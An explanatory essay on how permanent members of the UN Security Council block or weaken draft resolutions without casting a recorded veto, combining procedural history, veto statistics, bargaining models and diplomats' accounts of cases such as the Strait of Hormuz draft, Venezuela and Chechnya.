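# Veto threats that never reach a vote: how permanent members block and reshape Security Council drafts

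## How a resolution is drafted and what the veto record counts

The Security Council is the United Nations body with primary responsibility for international peace and security, and its decisions can bind every member state. Five of its fifteen members hold permanent seats (the P5): China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The General Assembly, where all UN members sit, elects the other ten for two-year terms (the E10).

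Any permanent member can defeat a resolution by voting against it, which is called a veto. It can also stop or weaken a resolution before the vote by declining to draft a text, warning in private that it will oppose one, or being so well known to oppose one that other states give up or write something milder. Diplomats call this a "hidden" or "pocket" veto, and veto statistics leave it out, according to *Living with the Veto* (2026) by Security Council Report, a New York non-profit that follows the Council's daily work. The omission matters to any agreement that would rely on the Council to enforce it, including a future international agreement on artificial intelligence. An enforcement resolution, which finds a breach or threat and imposes binding measures such as inspections or sanctions, can pass only if none of the five permanent members votes against it.

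### The voting rule

The veto rule is in Article 27(3) of the UN Charter and comes from a deal that the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States made at Yalta in February 1945. Smaller states attacked it at the San Francisco conference later that year. The great powers answered that nobody could expect them to accept a duty to act on a decision they had not agreed to, and that without the veto there would be no organisation.

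Under Article 27(3), a substantive decision needs nine votes in favour, including "the concurring votes of the permanent members" (Security Council Report, *The Veto*, 2024). Read literally, this would require all five permanent members to vote yes, but the Council has long treated an abstention as compatible with concurrence, and the International Court of Justice accepted that reading in 1971. A substantive resolution therefore passes if it gets at least nine votes and no permanent member votes against it. For example, a resolution condemning Iran's attacks on its Gulf neighbours passed by 13 votes to none on 11 March 2026, with China and Russia abstaining (PBS, *Russia and China veto watered down UN resolution*).

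The veto does not apply to procedural questions, which any nine members can decide. In February 2022 the Council used a procedural resolution to refer the war in Ukraine to the General Assembly, and Russia could not veto it. Russia also failed to stop a meeting on Iran's nuclear programme in September 2026. It argued, with China's support, that the agenda item no longer existed, but the meeting went ahead, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). The two states then vetoed the draft resolution.

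Article 27(3) also obliges a party to a dispute to abstain. This rule covers decisions under Chapter VI of the Charter, on the peaceful settlement of disputes, but not under Chapter VII, on coercive measures. A permanent member facing an enforcement resolution over its own conduct could therefore lawfully veto it. Even within Chapter VI, the rule has largely fallen out of use. Security Council Report cites eight cases of compliance between 1946 and 1951, then sixteen failures to comply between 1952 and 1990.

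### From the first text to the vote

A draft usually starts with the penholder, the Council member or members that by custom write the texts on a given subject. The United States, for example, is the penholder on Western Sahara. France, the United Kingdom and the United States (the P3) hold most of these roles.

UN News' *Journey of a Security Council resolution* describes the usual process. Specialists at the penholder's mission in New York sound out colleagues on the Council, regional groups and the country concerned. They then write a "zero draft", mainly to collect comments, and circulate it by email. Members reply by email, in conversation or over WhatsApp, and some comments come from ministries in their capitals. When a P3 member holds the pen, it often shows the text to the other two first, then to China and Russia, and then to the elected members.

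Most of this bargaining happens away from UN premises. Occasionally members move to closed consultations, which the public cannot attend and which leave no official record of what anyone said. Once the penholder thinks the text is ready, it may put the draft under a silence procedure, in which the draft proceeds to a vote if no member objects by a set deadline (Reuters, April 2026). A member that objects in time "breaks silence", and the penholder must then negotiate further or go ahead despite the objection.

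Next the draft goes "in blue", meaning that the UN Secretariat gives it a document number and issues it in blue type. A public vote normally follows within 24 hours. Members can still propose amendments, and under rule 33 of the Council's provisional rules of procedure the Council votes on those first. In October 2024 it considered two Algerian amendments before the American text on Western Sahara, according to Security Council Report's *Western Sahara* (2024). Amendments are substantive, so a permanent member can veto them too.

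| Step | Who takes part | What the public can find afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Zero draft | The penholder and the states it chooses to consult | Nothing |
| Talks among the P3, then the P5 | Permanent members | Nothing |
| Talks among all fifteen | All Council members | Nothing, unless someone leaks a text |
| Closed consultations | All Council members | Notice of the meeting, but no record of what anyone said |
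| Silence procedure | All Council members | Nothing |
| Draft in blue | All Council members | A numbered draft, reliably public only if a vote follows |
| Vote | All Council members, in public | The draft, the meeting record, each member's vote and any resolution |

Adopted texts are well documented. The UN Digital Library entry for *Security Council resolution 2797 (2025)* (UN Security Council, 2025), which renewed the Western Sahara mission, lists the draft's number, the meeting record and a summary of the vote, but nothing on earlier versions.

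A draft on the Strait of Hormuz shows how much can happen in the upper rows of the table. About a fifth of the world's oil passes through the strait, and Iran had been obstructing shipping there since the United States and Israel began striking Iranian targets on 28 February 2026. Bahrain, an elected member, wrote the draft with its Gulf neighbours and Jordan. Security Council Report's *Middle East Crisis* (2026) reconstructs the sequence. Bahrain circulated its zero draft on 21 March and revised it several times. A UN diplomat told Marine Link's reporter that China, Russia and France objected to one revision just before its silence deadline on 1 April. The Council held closed consultations the same day, at France's request. Bahrain put a text in blue on 2 April, postponed the vote, rewrote the text, and put a sixth revision in blue on 6 April. China and Russia vetoed it the next day. Eleven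 members voted in favour, and Colombia and Pakistan abstained.

The draft grew weaker before it reached a vote. The zero draft invoked Chapter VII and would have authorised states to use "all necessary means", the Council's standard phrase for military force, to keep the strait open. It also declared the Council ready to impose sanctions on those who interfered with navigation. Bahrain first dropped the reference to Chapter VII but kept the authorisation of force, then limited it to "defensive" means, as France had suggested. The version put to a vote replaced the authorisation with encouragement for interested states to coordinate defensive efforts, such as escorting merchant ships, and declared the Council ready to "consider" further measures.

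The official record contains only that last version. The rest is public because Security Council Report and journalists had sources in the talks. Arab News' *Bahrain postpones vote on UN resolution aimed at reopening Strait of Hormuz* (2026) relied on two diplomats who spoke anonymously because the consultations were private.

### The hidden veto and its outcomes

A cast veto is a permanent member's negative vote that defeats a draft with the nine votes otherwise needed to pass. A hidden veto occurs when a draft is blocked or weakened because members expect a permanent member to veto it, and no veto is cast. That expectation may rest on an explicit threat, in which the permanent member says publicly or privately that it will veto a text, or on an implicit threat, in which it signals opposition and others read the signal as a likely veto. Implicit threats are harder to establish than explicit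 ones, which at least produce anecdotes.

A hidden veto can end in any of four ways:

- The Council never takes up the subject, because members expect a permanent member to block whatever they might propose.
- Members discuss the subject, but nobody writes a draft, or its author never circulates it to the whole Council.
- A sponsor circulates a draft and withdraws it before a vote.
- The Council adopts a draft after its sponsor has taken out what a permanent member would not accept.

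The last of these is especially easy to miss, since the record shows a successful resolution.

The Hormuz draft fits none of them neatly, because it lost most of its force and was then vetoed anyway. The veto record does not show the earlier weakening. Not every change was a response to a threatened veto. Bahrain dropped Chapter VII in response to Chinese and Russian objections, so the connection there is fairly direct. But Colombia, which has no veto, also helped rewrite the passage on sanctions, and African elected members obtained wording on the safety of navigation. France is harder to place, because it has a veto, broke silence and got much of what it asked for, yet nothing in Security Council Report's account suggests that it threatened to vote no. A weaker text is evidence of a hidden veto only if something connects the change to an expected negative vote.

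Drafts that are never formally tabled need the same caution. In March 2026 France wrote its own text on the strait and showed it to a few Council members, but never formally tabled it. Parts of it ended up in Bahrain's draft, so the French text may have been a contribution to the negotiations on that draft, even though it looks like a draft that its author never circulated to the whole Council.

### The official count

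Between 1946 and the end of 2025, the permanent members cast 320 vetoes on 264 draft resolutions and amendments, by Security Council Report's count. The Soviet Union and its successor Russia cast 155, the United States 94, the United Kingdom 30, China 21 and France 18. France and the United Kingdom have cast none since 23 December 1989, when they joined the United States in blocking a draft condemning the US invasion of Panama.

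The 1990s had the fewest vetoed drafts of any decade, with ten. Security Council Report plausibly attributes this to American predominance and unusually good relations among the P5. But the count excludes vetoes that were feared and never cast. In 1999, NATO began one of the decade's largest military operations, the war over Kosovo, without the Council's authorisation because its members feared a veto by Russia and possibly China.

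The permanent members vetoed 30 proposals from 1990 to 2014 and 37 from 2015 to 2024, about three times the earlier yearly rate. Fourteen of those 37 concerned the civil war in Syria. In 2024 they vetoed seven drafts, the most in any year since 1986.

In 2026, up to the end of October, permanent members vetoed three more drafts:

| Date | Draft | Vetoes cast by | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
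| 7 April | Shipping in the Strait of Hormuz | China and Russia | 11 |
| 17 September | Renewal of the expert panel monitoring sanctions on Iran | China and Russia | 11 |
| 30 October | Moroccan sovereignty over Western Sahara and an end to the UN mission there | Russia | 11 |

The figure for Western Sahara comes from The Rio Times' *Russia Vetoes US Sahara Draft Backed by 11* (2026). The three drafts together add five vetoes, bringing the total to 325 vetoes on 267 drafts and amendments.

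Since April 2022, casting a veto has also automatically required the General Assembly to debate the matter within ten working days, unless it is already meeting on the subject in an emergency special session. The Assembly took up the Iran veto on 1 October, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026). If a sponsor drops a draft under threat of a veto, the rule does not require a debate, so the permanent member also avoids having to account for its position there.

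Sponsors decide which drafts come to a vote, so the rise in vetoes since 2015 is not a clean measure of growing obstruction. Security Council Report notes that some sponsors table a text they know will fail, to show support for a cause and put each member's position on record. Russia, which had an obvious interest in the matter, made a similar point to the General Assembly in 2022, when it attributed many vetoes to tactical struggle and the wish to make an opponent look bad. If sponsors have become more willing to force a vote, the count now includes some refusals that would once have stayed hidden, and it would rise even if the P5 were no more obstructive than before.

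### Why published totals differ

Much of the disagreement between published figures comes from whether they count vetoed drafts or individual vetoes. When China and Russia together vetoed the Hormuz draft, they defeated one draft and cast two vetoes. The P3 jointly vetoed ten drafts on South Africa and Namibia between 1974 and 1981, which adds ten to a count of drafts and thirty to a count of vetoes.

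Private meetings cause a smaller discrepancy. The five national totals above add up to 318, not 320, because they omit two vetoes on the appointment of a Secretary-General, in March 1953 and November 1996. The Council voted in private both times, and its communiqués did not name the state responsible. Loraine Sievers and Sam Daws, whose handbook is a standard work on Council procedure, therefore include both vetoes in the overall total but assign neither to a state in SCProcedure's *Vetoes of draft resolutions and proposed amendments cast in formal Security Council* (2025). Security Council Report draws on this table. The Soviet Union later acknowledged the 1953 veto, and the United States acknowledged the 1996 one.

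Amendments and votes on single paragraphs are harder to count. Sievers and Daws count the American veto of an amendment on Gaza in December 2023 and the two Russian vetoes of European amendments on Ukraine in February 2025. The veto list kept by the UN's Dag Hammarskjöld Library omits all three, although it includes amendments that the Soviet Union vetoed in 1961. Vetoes of single paragraphs are also counted inconsistently. Both lists have three entries for American vetoes on 10 May 1985, all on one draft about Nicaragua. But when the United Kingdom vetoed two paragraphs of a draft on Southern Rhodesia in September 1972 and then the whole text, Sievers and Daws made a single entry and put the paragraph vetoes in a footnote.

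Some totals are also out of date. Security Council Report's page of February 2024 still gave 293 vetoes, although the Sievers and Daws table implies 308 by that date. The same page lists 16 vetoes for France and 29 for the United Kingdom, while the newer table lists 18 and 30. Neither country has cast a veto since 1989, so these differences must come from how the vetoes were counted.

None of these differences is large, and no choice among the counting rules would bring a hidden veto into the total.

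### When a permanent member's "no" is not a veto

On 30 December 2014 the Council voted on a Palestinian draft submitted by Jordan, then an elected member. The draft set a twelve-month deadline for a peace agreement with Israel and called for Israel to withdraw from occupied territory by the end of 2017. Eight members voted in favour, the United States and Australia voted against, and five members, including the United Kingdom, abstained.

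The Palestinian draft received eight yes votes, one short of the nine it needed, so it would have failed regardless of the American vote against it, which had no more legal effect than Australia's. Neither the SCProcedure table nor the Dag Hammarskjöld Library list has an entry for that day. If one of the five abstainers had voted yes, the American vote would have been a veto. The draft would still have failed, but the statistics would have included it.

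Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, afterwards thanked the presidents of Nigeria and Rwanda, which had both abstained, and said that each had promised him not to support the text. A permanent member that wants to block a draft can avoid using its veto by persuading enough other members to abstain. The draft still fails, but no veto is recorded, and since 2022 the member also avoids the General Assembly debate that a veto triggers.

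The same thing happened, by a wider margin, on 30 October 2026. Russia vetoed the American draft on Western Sahara, and the Council voted the same afternoon on a rival Russian text to extend the UN mission there for a year. *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated* (Lederer, 2026) reports three votes in favour, one against by the United States, and eleven abstentions. The American vote did not count as a veto because the draft had too few votes to pass anyway.

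According to the tallies in the Sievers and Daws table, seven of the 61 proposals that permanent members vetoed between 2001 and September 2025 had exactly nine votes in favour, the minimum needed to pass. They include drafts on Myanmar in 2007, Zimbabwe in 2008 and Venezuela in 2019. If one supporter had abstained in any of those seven votes, the proposal would still have failed, but the permanent member's negative vote would not have counted as a veto.

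## Bargaining theory: why a veto can shape a text without being cast

Political scientists usually analyse vetoes with a model that began as an account of local budget referendums. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, considered a committee, such as a school board, that proposes a level of spending which voters can accept or reject but cannot change. If they reject it, spending falls back to a level fixed by law. In Oregon, for example, a school district could levy an amount based on its spending in 1916, rising by 6 per cent a year, without asking voters. A board that wants to spend as much as possible proposes the largest budget that a majority prefers to the fallback. It can ask for more when the fallback is worse for voters.

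The committee in this model is the agenda setter. The reasoning also works when a single veto holder replaces the voters. *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and McCarty, 2004) reviews many such versions, mostly about the US Congress and president.

### One drafter and one veto holder

In a simple model, the strength of a resolution's enforcement measures ranges from 0 to 100. The status quo is 0, meaning no measures. The drafter wants 80, perhaps compulsory inspections backed by sanctions, and a permanent member wants 20, perhaps a duty to file reports. Each judges a text only by its distance from what it wants, and each knows what the other wants. The drafter makes one offer, enough other members support it, and the permanent member either lets it pass or vetoes it.

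Without a resolution, the permanent member is 20 points from its ideal. A text at 40 also leaves it 20 points away, so it will accept anything up to 40 and veto anything stronger. In general, if the status quo is q and the permanent member's ideal is a higher point p, the strongest text it will accept is 2p − q, here 2 × 20 − 0 = 40. At exactly 40 the permanent member is indifferent, and in this model an indifferent member lets the text pass. The drafter prefers 40 to no resolution, so it offers 40 and the Council adopts it.

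The public record would show a successful resolution and no veto, although the drafter got only half of what it wanted. The permanent member need not have threatened anyone or even objected. The drafter expected a stronger text to be vetoed, so it wrote a weaker one. Political scientists call this an anticipated reaction.

Changing the details changes the text, but only one of these cases ends in a veto:

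| Situation | Text offered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has a veto | 80 | Adopted |
| The permanent member wants 50 | 80 | Adopted |
| The permanent member wants 20 | 40 | Adopted |
| The permanent member wants 20 and holds the pen | 20 | Adopted |
| The permanent member wants 20, and measures at 10 already exist | 30 | Adopted |
| The permanent member wants 0 | None | No draft |
| The permanent member wants 20, but the drafter thinks it wants 30 | 60 | Vetoed |

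If the permanent member drafts the text and others cannot amend it, the member proposes 20. The state that wanted 80 still votes yes, because 20 is better than nothing. Even if others could propose amendments, the permanent member could veto any that went above 20, then let its own text pass.

Existing measures limit what a drafter can get. If they already stand at 10, the strongest measures the permanent member will accept drop from 40 to 30. If they stand anywhere between 20 and 80, they stay unchanged, because the permanent member would veto anything stronger and the drafter would not propose anything weaker. But if the measures expire on a fixed date, the fallback returns to 0, and a permanent member that wants them gone only has to block their renewal.

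A permanent member that wants 0 will veto every possible text. The drafter gains nothing by writing one, so it won't write a draft if doing so takes any effort. This is the most complete form of blocking in the example.

When everyone knows what everyone else wants, vetoes should never happen. Cameron and McCarty conclude that the power a veto confers cannot be inferred from how often vetoes are cast. A permanent member that gets a resolution cut in half and one that prevents it altogether may both have cast no vetoes.

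### Vetoes that result from a misjudgement

Permanent members do cast vetoes, so at least one assumption must be wrong. The most obvious one to question is that the drafter knows what the permanent member wants. Suppose the drafter wrongly believes that the member wants 30. It then expects the member to accept anything up to 60 and offers 60, but the member vetoes it. The status quo stays at 0, although both states would have preferred a text at, say, 35.

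A drafter may also take this risk knowingly. Suppose it thinks the permanent member is either a hardliner that wants 20, with probability π, or a moderate that wants 30. Either type would accept an offer of 40, which leaves the drafter 40 points from its ideal. An offer of 60 leaves the drafter 20 points away if the member is a moderate, but 80 points away if the member is a hardliner and vetoes the text. The drafter's average distance from its ideal when it offers 60 is therefore 20(1 − π) + 80π, or 20 + 60π, which is less than 40 only if π is below one third.

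If drafters' estimates are right on average, vetoes become more common as the chance of facing a hardliner rises from zero towards one third, because drafters keep offering 60. Above one third, drafters switch to 40 and vetoes stop. A Council with more hardliners could therefore have fewer vetoes and weaker resolutions.

Cameron and McCarty show that cast vetoes still become more likely as the expected gap between the two sides widens. A drafter that wanted only 50, for instance, would risk a veto only if it put the chance of a hardliner below one fifth. But this relationship depends on drafters continuing to take that risk, and they have good reason to stop when they expect to lose.

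The permanent member has a reason to hide what it wants. A moderate that wants 30 much prefers a text at 40 to one at 60, so it may threaten to veto anything above 40 even though it would accept 60. Drafters know this and discount such threats. In a 1989 model by the economist Steven Matthews, which Cameron and McCarty set out, bluffing carries no penalty, so a statement can at most separate veto holders that would accept the drafter's ideal text from those that claim they would not. Threats can still win concessions, a prediction that studies of US presidents broadly support. Because some threats are bluffs, a drafter may weaken a text to avoid a veto that would never have come.

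Negotiating before the vote lets a drafter find out more. It can circulate a text at 60, hear the objections and come back with 40, much as Bahrain kept revising its draft on the Strait of Hormuz. But a permanent member that expects a second offer may reject an acceptable first one. Economists disagree more about who gains from this than about whether it happens. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, 2022) shows that a patient veto holder can sometimes use its private knowledge to take away most of the proposer's advantage. Under other conditions, the proposer does as well as if it could commit in advance to all its future offers.

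A veto holder can also be the side that lacks information. Ali, Mihm and Siga (2026), in *The Cherry-Picking Trap*, study a proposer that knows which policies are workable and a responder that may be unable to judge the one proposed. The responder has to ask why the proposer chose that policy over the others. In their example, the proposer chooses among eight policies, and the responder has a one in four chance of being able to evaluate the proposal. The proposer picks a policy that benefits both sides about 84 per cent of the time, yet the responder accepts only about 34 per cent of proposals. Both sides can do better when the responder is more likely to understand the text, which gives a penholder a reason to involve a suspicious permanent member early.

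### Vetoes that sponsors expect

Few Security Council vetoes probably result from misjudgement. According to *Bargaining in the UN Security Council* (Allen and Yuen, 2022), members deal with each other so often that they almost always know when a veto is coming. A sponsor that calls a vote anyway usually has some purpose other than passing the draft.

The vote on Venezuela on 28 February 2019 is a clear example. Juan Guaidó, the president of Venezuela's National Assembly, had declared himself interim president in January, challenging Nicolás Maduro. The United States recognised Guaidó and drafted a resolution calling for new presidential elections and access for humanitarian aid. Russia, which supported Maduro, wrote a rival text. The day before the meeting, Security Council Report's *Venezuela* (2019) predicted that the American draft would be vetoed and the Russian one would fall short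 of nine votes.

Both predictions were right. The American draft received nine votes in favour and three against, from China, Russia and South Africa, with three abstentions. The Russian draft received four in favour and seven against, with four abstentions. Indonesia's representative told the Council that all fifteen members had come knowing they would not reach the consensus needed to adopt a resolution, according to the UN Security Council's verbatim record, *The situation in the Bolivarian Republic of Venezuela* (2019).

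The United States softened its draft before the vote. An early version declared the situation a threat to international peace and security under Chapter VII. The final version expressed only "deep concern" and added the word "peaceful" in three paragraphs. Security Council Report attributes these changes to elected members that wanted to rule out military intervention. The changes do not seem to have been aimed at winning over China or Russia, and France's representative complained after the vote that the countries that blocked the draft had refused to take part in the negotiations.

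These concessions make sense if the purpose was to reach nine votes. With only eight, the draft would have failed anyway, as the Palestinian draft did in 2014, and nobody could have blamed a veto. The British representative pointed out that the Russian text had failed to get enough votes "whereas the American text was vetoed". Russia's representative replied that this was exactly why the Americans had staged the vote. Elliott Abrams, the US envoy, said he was pleased that a clear majority had supported the draft. Two days earlier, Abrams had declined to predict a Russian veto but said that one would be "shameful", according to Fox News' *US seeks vote on UN resolution to allow aid into Venezuela* (2019).

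In the worked example, suppose that the permanent member wants 20 and the drafter insists on 80 to provoke a veto. The drafter gives up a resolution it could have had at 40, so the publicity has to be worth more than 40 points to it. If the permanent member wants 0, the drafter has no resolution to lose, and even a small benefit from the publicity is enough. Sponsors should therefore be most willing to stage a vote when negotiation has little chance of success.

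One version of this idea, the "blame game" model of Tim Groseclose and Nolan McCarty, depends on an audience that does not yet know how extreme the veto holder is. Cameron and McCarty explain that without this uncertainty the audience would learn nothing from a veto, so the proposer might as well compromise. The model only partly fits the Venezuela vote, because China and Russia had already made their support for Maduro plain. The vote showed more about the size of the majority on the other side.

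*As seen with Venezuela, Council members are increasingly using votes to highlight* (Sievers and Daws, 2019) gives the same motive for many drafts that their sponsors expect to lose. It counts twenty drafts vetoed from 2010 to early 2019, all predictably, compared with fourteen in the previous decade. The number of drafts that fell short of nine votes rose from one to nine. A greater readiness to use the veto could not have caused this second increase. Lobbying for abstentions may account for some of it, but sponsors also seem to have become more willing to lose in public.

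On this account, most vetoes are cast either because the sponsor made a mistake or because it wanted to make a refusal public. The number of vetoes can therefore fall because sponsors have given up on a subject, even if the permanent members block as much as before.

### When a state can act without the Council

A veto does not always preserve the status quo, because some states can act alone or with allies if the Council refuses. Erik Voeten's *Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action* (2001) examines how this possibility changes the bargaining. A state with a credible option outside the Council can win concessions from veto holders, because vetoing its text may not stop it from acting.

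The worked example shows why, although its numbers are not Voeten's. Suppose the drafter could act without the Council and bring about enforcement at 70. Acting alone would bring expense, risk and lost legitimacy equivalent to 5 points. The permanent member still wants 20. If it believes that a veto would lead to unilateral action at 70, it will accept any text up to 70, since blocking the resolution would not give it a weaker outcome. The drafter therefore offers 70, whereas the same member's veto had previously held the text to 40. The Council adopts the resolution, and the drafter avoids the burden of acting alone.

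The threat is credible as long as the drafter would rather act alone than do nothing. In the example, it would still be credible if the cost of acting alone were 60 points. The drafter would also end up 10 points from its ideal, for a total loss of 70, compared with a loss of 80 under the status quo.

The permanent member may not know whether the drafter would act alone, and a drafter that would not has an incentive to pretend it would. If the permanent member puts the probability of unilateral action at r, the strongest text it will accept is 40 + 30r, which is 55 when r is one half. But a drafter that loses 5 by acting alone will not settle for less than 65, so no text is acceptable to both. The drafter acts without the Council, and the outcome is 70. If the permanent member had known that the threat was real, both states would have preferred a resolution at, say, 67.

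Uncertainty about the outside option can therefore lead to unilateral action even when a compromise exists. The theory also explains why other permanent members might approve an American operation they dislike. In *Bargaining in the Security Council*, a review of Allen and Yuen's book, Johansson reports their view that increased cooperation after the Cold War was partly a way to restrain the United States by making some concessions to it.

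Kosovo is harder to interpret. NATO's action without a resolution in 1999 could be read as a failed bargain of the kind just described, or as an outcome that suited both sides. Allen and Yuen argue, in Johansson's summary, that Russia privately approved of NATO bombing without the Council's authorisation and then used the bombing to reinforce its public position. If so, the feared veto was part of an arrangement that let Russia oppose the war in public without stopping it.

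### How the rules help weaker members

In Voeten's model, states that can act alone have an advantage. In their book, Allen and Yuen build on this model, using the same kind of one-dimensional scale, but argue that the Council's rules also give influence to members without a veto or a large army. Their earlier article, *Action or inaction* (2020), presents data on which issues the Council takes up and which it neglects. The book adds the role of the Council president.

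The Council presidency rotates monthly among the members in English alphabetical order. The president sets the provisional agenda, schedules meetings, and can choose between a public meeting and closed consultations. Meeting time is scarce, and presidents want to reach agreements during their month, so Allen and Yuen expect them to avoid subjects that would end in a veto. They find that a meeting is much less likely when the permanent members' preferences are far apart, but more likely when the subject matters to the president.

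The choice between a public and a closed meeting matters because states can suffer for what they do in public. An unpopular veto may embarrass a government, while a concession to a rival may anger its supporters at home. Suppose the permanent member in the example would lose 10 points in reputation by casting a veto. It will then accept a text up to 50. If it would instead lose 10 points by visibly conceding, it will accept a text only up to 30. A president who favours a strong text might want publicity in the first case and closed talks in the second. Closed talks can hide how a member reached its position, but the final vote is always public.

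Allen and Yuen use sanctions on North Korea to illustrate the benefits of secrecy. China wanted to slow North Korea's nuclear programme without bringing down its government and sending refugees across the border. Private talks let China accept some sanctions while limiting their severity. Allen and Yuen also cite Resolution 1674, which endorsed the "responsibility to protect", the doctrine that states must protect their populations from atrocities and that others may have to act if they fail. China and Russia had serious misgivings, but accepted a text that limited what the Council could do and required its approval for any action.

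The president's power has limits, however. Finke, in *Conditional Agenda-Setting in the UN Security Council*, points out that one month is too short to shape a peacekeeping mandate that members have negotiated for much longer. Using speeches from 1995 to 2020, Finke finds that members whose rhetoric is close to the president's are more likely to vote yes on resolutions about urgent security threats, but no such effect for resolutions that require long-term planning. Other members can also overrule the president on the agenda. In January 2019 the Council voted nine to four, with two abstentions, to discuss Venezuela under a new agenda item, despite opposition from China and Russia.

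Presidents do not always avoid issues on which agreement is unlikely. Finke cites research by Magnus Lundgren and Mark Klamberg showing that conflicts on which members disagree are more likely to enter the agenda of public meetings. The repeated drafts on Syria, which their sponsors knew would be vetoed, are hard to explain if presidents care mainly about reaching agreements. Johansson finds Allen and Yuen's approach promising but lists numerous factual and editing errors in their book, including a mistaken claim about how many resolutions the Council has passed on the Arab–Israeli conflict. The book's general argument does not depend on those errors, but its historical details need checking.

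### Where the Council differs from the models

The original agenda-setter model assumes a single proposer, one vote and complete certainty. It also leaves out coalitions and deals across subjects, as Romer and Rosenthal acknowledged. Rosenthal later called these restrictions "enormous" in *The Setter Model* (2012). Voeten's model relaxes the assumption that rejection preserves the status quo, and Allen and Yuen's adds the president and the drawbacks of acting in public. All three models still place preferences on a single scale.

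Having five veto holders rather than one changes little on such a scale. If one wants 20 and another wants 35, their ceilings are 40 and 70, so the text cannot exceed 40. But a real resolution contains many separate provisions. A permanent member might accept intrusive inspections if the drafter drops sanctions, or agree to both if the mandate lasts only a year. The resulting text could be stronger than the original in one respect and weaker in another, so a single number cannot describe the trade.

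The drafter's monopoly is also less secure than in the model. Other members can table their own texts, as Russia did on Venezuela, and penholders almost always ask for comments before presenting a final offer. Elected members can demand changes in return for their votes, since a draft needs nine votes to pass. A draft may therefore stop at 40 because its sponsor needed elected members' support, even if no permanent member would have vetoed 60.

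Council members also expect to meet again the next day on another subject, so a permanent member may veto an acceptable text to gain a reputation for toughness, or let an unwelcome one pass to preserve goodwill. *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (2026) models the second possibility with a party that vetoes a proposal only when its immediate gain from blocking exceeds the future loss it expects as a result. Otherwise it may stand aside despite its opposition. In the Council, that means abstaining, so an abstention can come from a state that disliked the text almost enough to veto it.

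Side payments can also hide a veto's influence. Studies cited by Finke describe how permanent members can use aid and other economic resources to influence elected members, and a drafter could in principle compensate a veto holder too. If the text in the example moved from 40 to 60, the drafter would gain 20 points and the permanent member would lose 20. Compensating the permanent member would be worthwhile only if the drafter valued each point more than the permanent member did. A strong resolution might then pass without its text showing what the drafter had given up elsewhere.

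Finally, the models assume that a veto holder will accept an offer that leaves it no better off than before. Laboratory experiments with the ultimatum game cast some doubt on this. In the game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and both get nothing if the other refuses. Cameron and McCarty note that players often reject small shares and that proposers tend to offer more than the theory predicts. The game differs from a veto over policy in several ways, and governments are not individual players. But if permanent members behave similarly, a drafter might have to offer less than 40 to avoid a veto, and the simple model would underestimate how much the veto weakens a text.

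## What diplomats and observers report about drafting and closed talks

Bargaining theory predicts that states will soften or abandon drafts that a permanent member would veto, and people who have taken part in Council negotiations say this happens. They also say that permanent members influence which subjects the Council discusses and who writes the first draft, which can make a veto threat unnecessary.

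### Private warnings and subjects that members avoid

Nahory (2004), in *The Hidden Veto*, argued that the five permanent members still controlled the Council through private warnings, although they had cast few vetoes since the Cold War. Such warnings let a government stop a text without defending itself in public. Nahory wrote for Global Policy Forum, an organisation that monitored the UN, and wanted the veto abolished. The essay draws on public records, earlier books and diplomats' remarks, and reports no interviews. Those remarks include one by Curtis Ward of Jamaica, who told the Council in August 2001 that "the mere presence of the threat of the veto" determined how the Council worked.

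According to Nahory, the P5 use veto warnings to keep subjects out of the monthly programme of work, which the Council president negotiates with the other members. The essay lists Chechnya, Tibet, Xinjiang and Northern Ireland among the conflicts that the Council ignored because a permanent member considered them its own affair. Agenda decisions are procedural and cannot be vetoed, but Nahory reports that the P5 insist on treating them as if they could be.

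The main example is Russia's war against separatists in Chechnya. Peter van Walsum, the Dutch ambassador during the Netherlands' 1999–2000 term on the Council, brought up the war in a debate on another subject. Sergey Lavrov, then Russia's ambassador, immediately interrupted and made clear that Russia would block further discussion. The Council president ruled van Walsum out of order, and by Nahory's account the matter never came up again.

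Van Walsum could in principle have sought a procedural vote, but he would have needed nine members willing to confront Russia over a war on its own territory. The later silence may therefore have resulted as much from a lack of votes as from the veto. Nahory also mentions an apparent deal in 1999, in which Russia dropped a veto threat on Iraq and the United States did not pursue the issue of Chechnya, but gives no source for it.

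Nahory wrote that elected members learn early in their terms that raising certain subjects has serious consequences, and that after several warnings they stop raising them. The essay calls this self-censorship a "double hidden veto". It closely resembles the anticipated reaction in the bargaining models.

Some of the essay's broader claims are weaker. Nahory estimates that hidden vetoes "must add up to many hundreds" but concedes that nobody can count them. Nahory also infers that a threat usually comes from one permanent member acting alone, because only 27 of the 216 vetoes up to April 2004 involved more than one member. But cast vetoes are a poor guide to who makes successful threats.

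Most Council meetings are now public, although the essay also says the Council does most of its business in private. The Council held 235 public meetings, 20 private meetings and 115 closed consultations in 2025, according to Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). However, members do most of their drafting outside all of these.

### Threats, the agenda and Darfur

In *Beyond the Veto*, Gifkins (2021) gives a more systematic account, based on earlier research, public meeting records and leaked American diplomatic cables. She describes three ways permanent members extend their power beyond the vote: informal vetoes, control of the agenda, and penholding.

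Gifkins defines an informal veto as a threat during negotiations to veto all or part of a resolution. The Council's process for choosing a Secretary-General includes a version of this. Before the formal vote, the Council holds straw polls in which permanent members can use ballots of a different colour. A candidate then learns that a veto is likely, but not which state would cast it.

Gifkins finds that veto threats rarely stop an entire resolution. An exception came in 2003, when the United States sought authorisation to invade Iraq and its draft never came to a vote because France and Russia threatened to veto it. More often, the Council drops the disputed provision and adopts the rest, as it did in 2019 when the United States objected to wording on reproductive health care for survivors of sexual violence.

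This finding is a judgement about known cases rather than a count, and it applies only to drafts that somebody had begun. Complete blocking could be more common than these cases suggest. Sponsors who lose a paragraph to a threat can complain about it afterwards, but if members avoid a subject altogether, there may be no text to complain about and no sponsor to do so.

Council members can delay action without threatening a veto by keeping a conflict off the agenda. In late 2003, government forces and allied militias were attacking civilians in Darfur, in western Sudan. The United States and the United Kingdom resisted efforts to put Darfur on the Council's agenda until well into 2004. Gifkins reports that they feared doing so would jeopardise peace talks between Sudan's government and the south. In May 2004, Nahory published a list of conflicts that the Council was ignoring, which still included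 Sudan.

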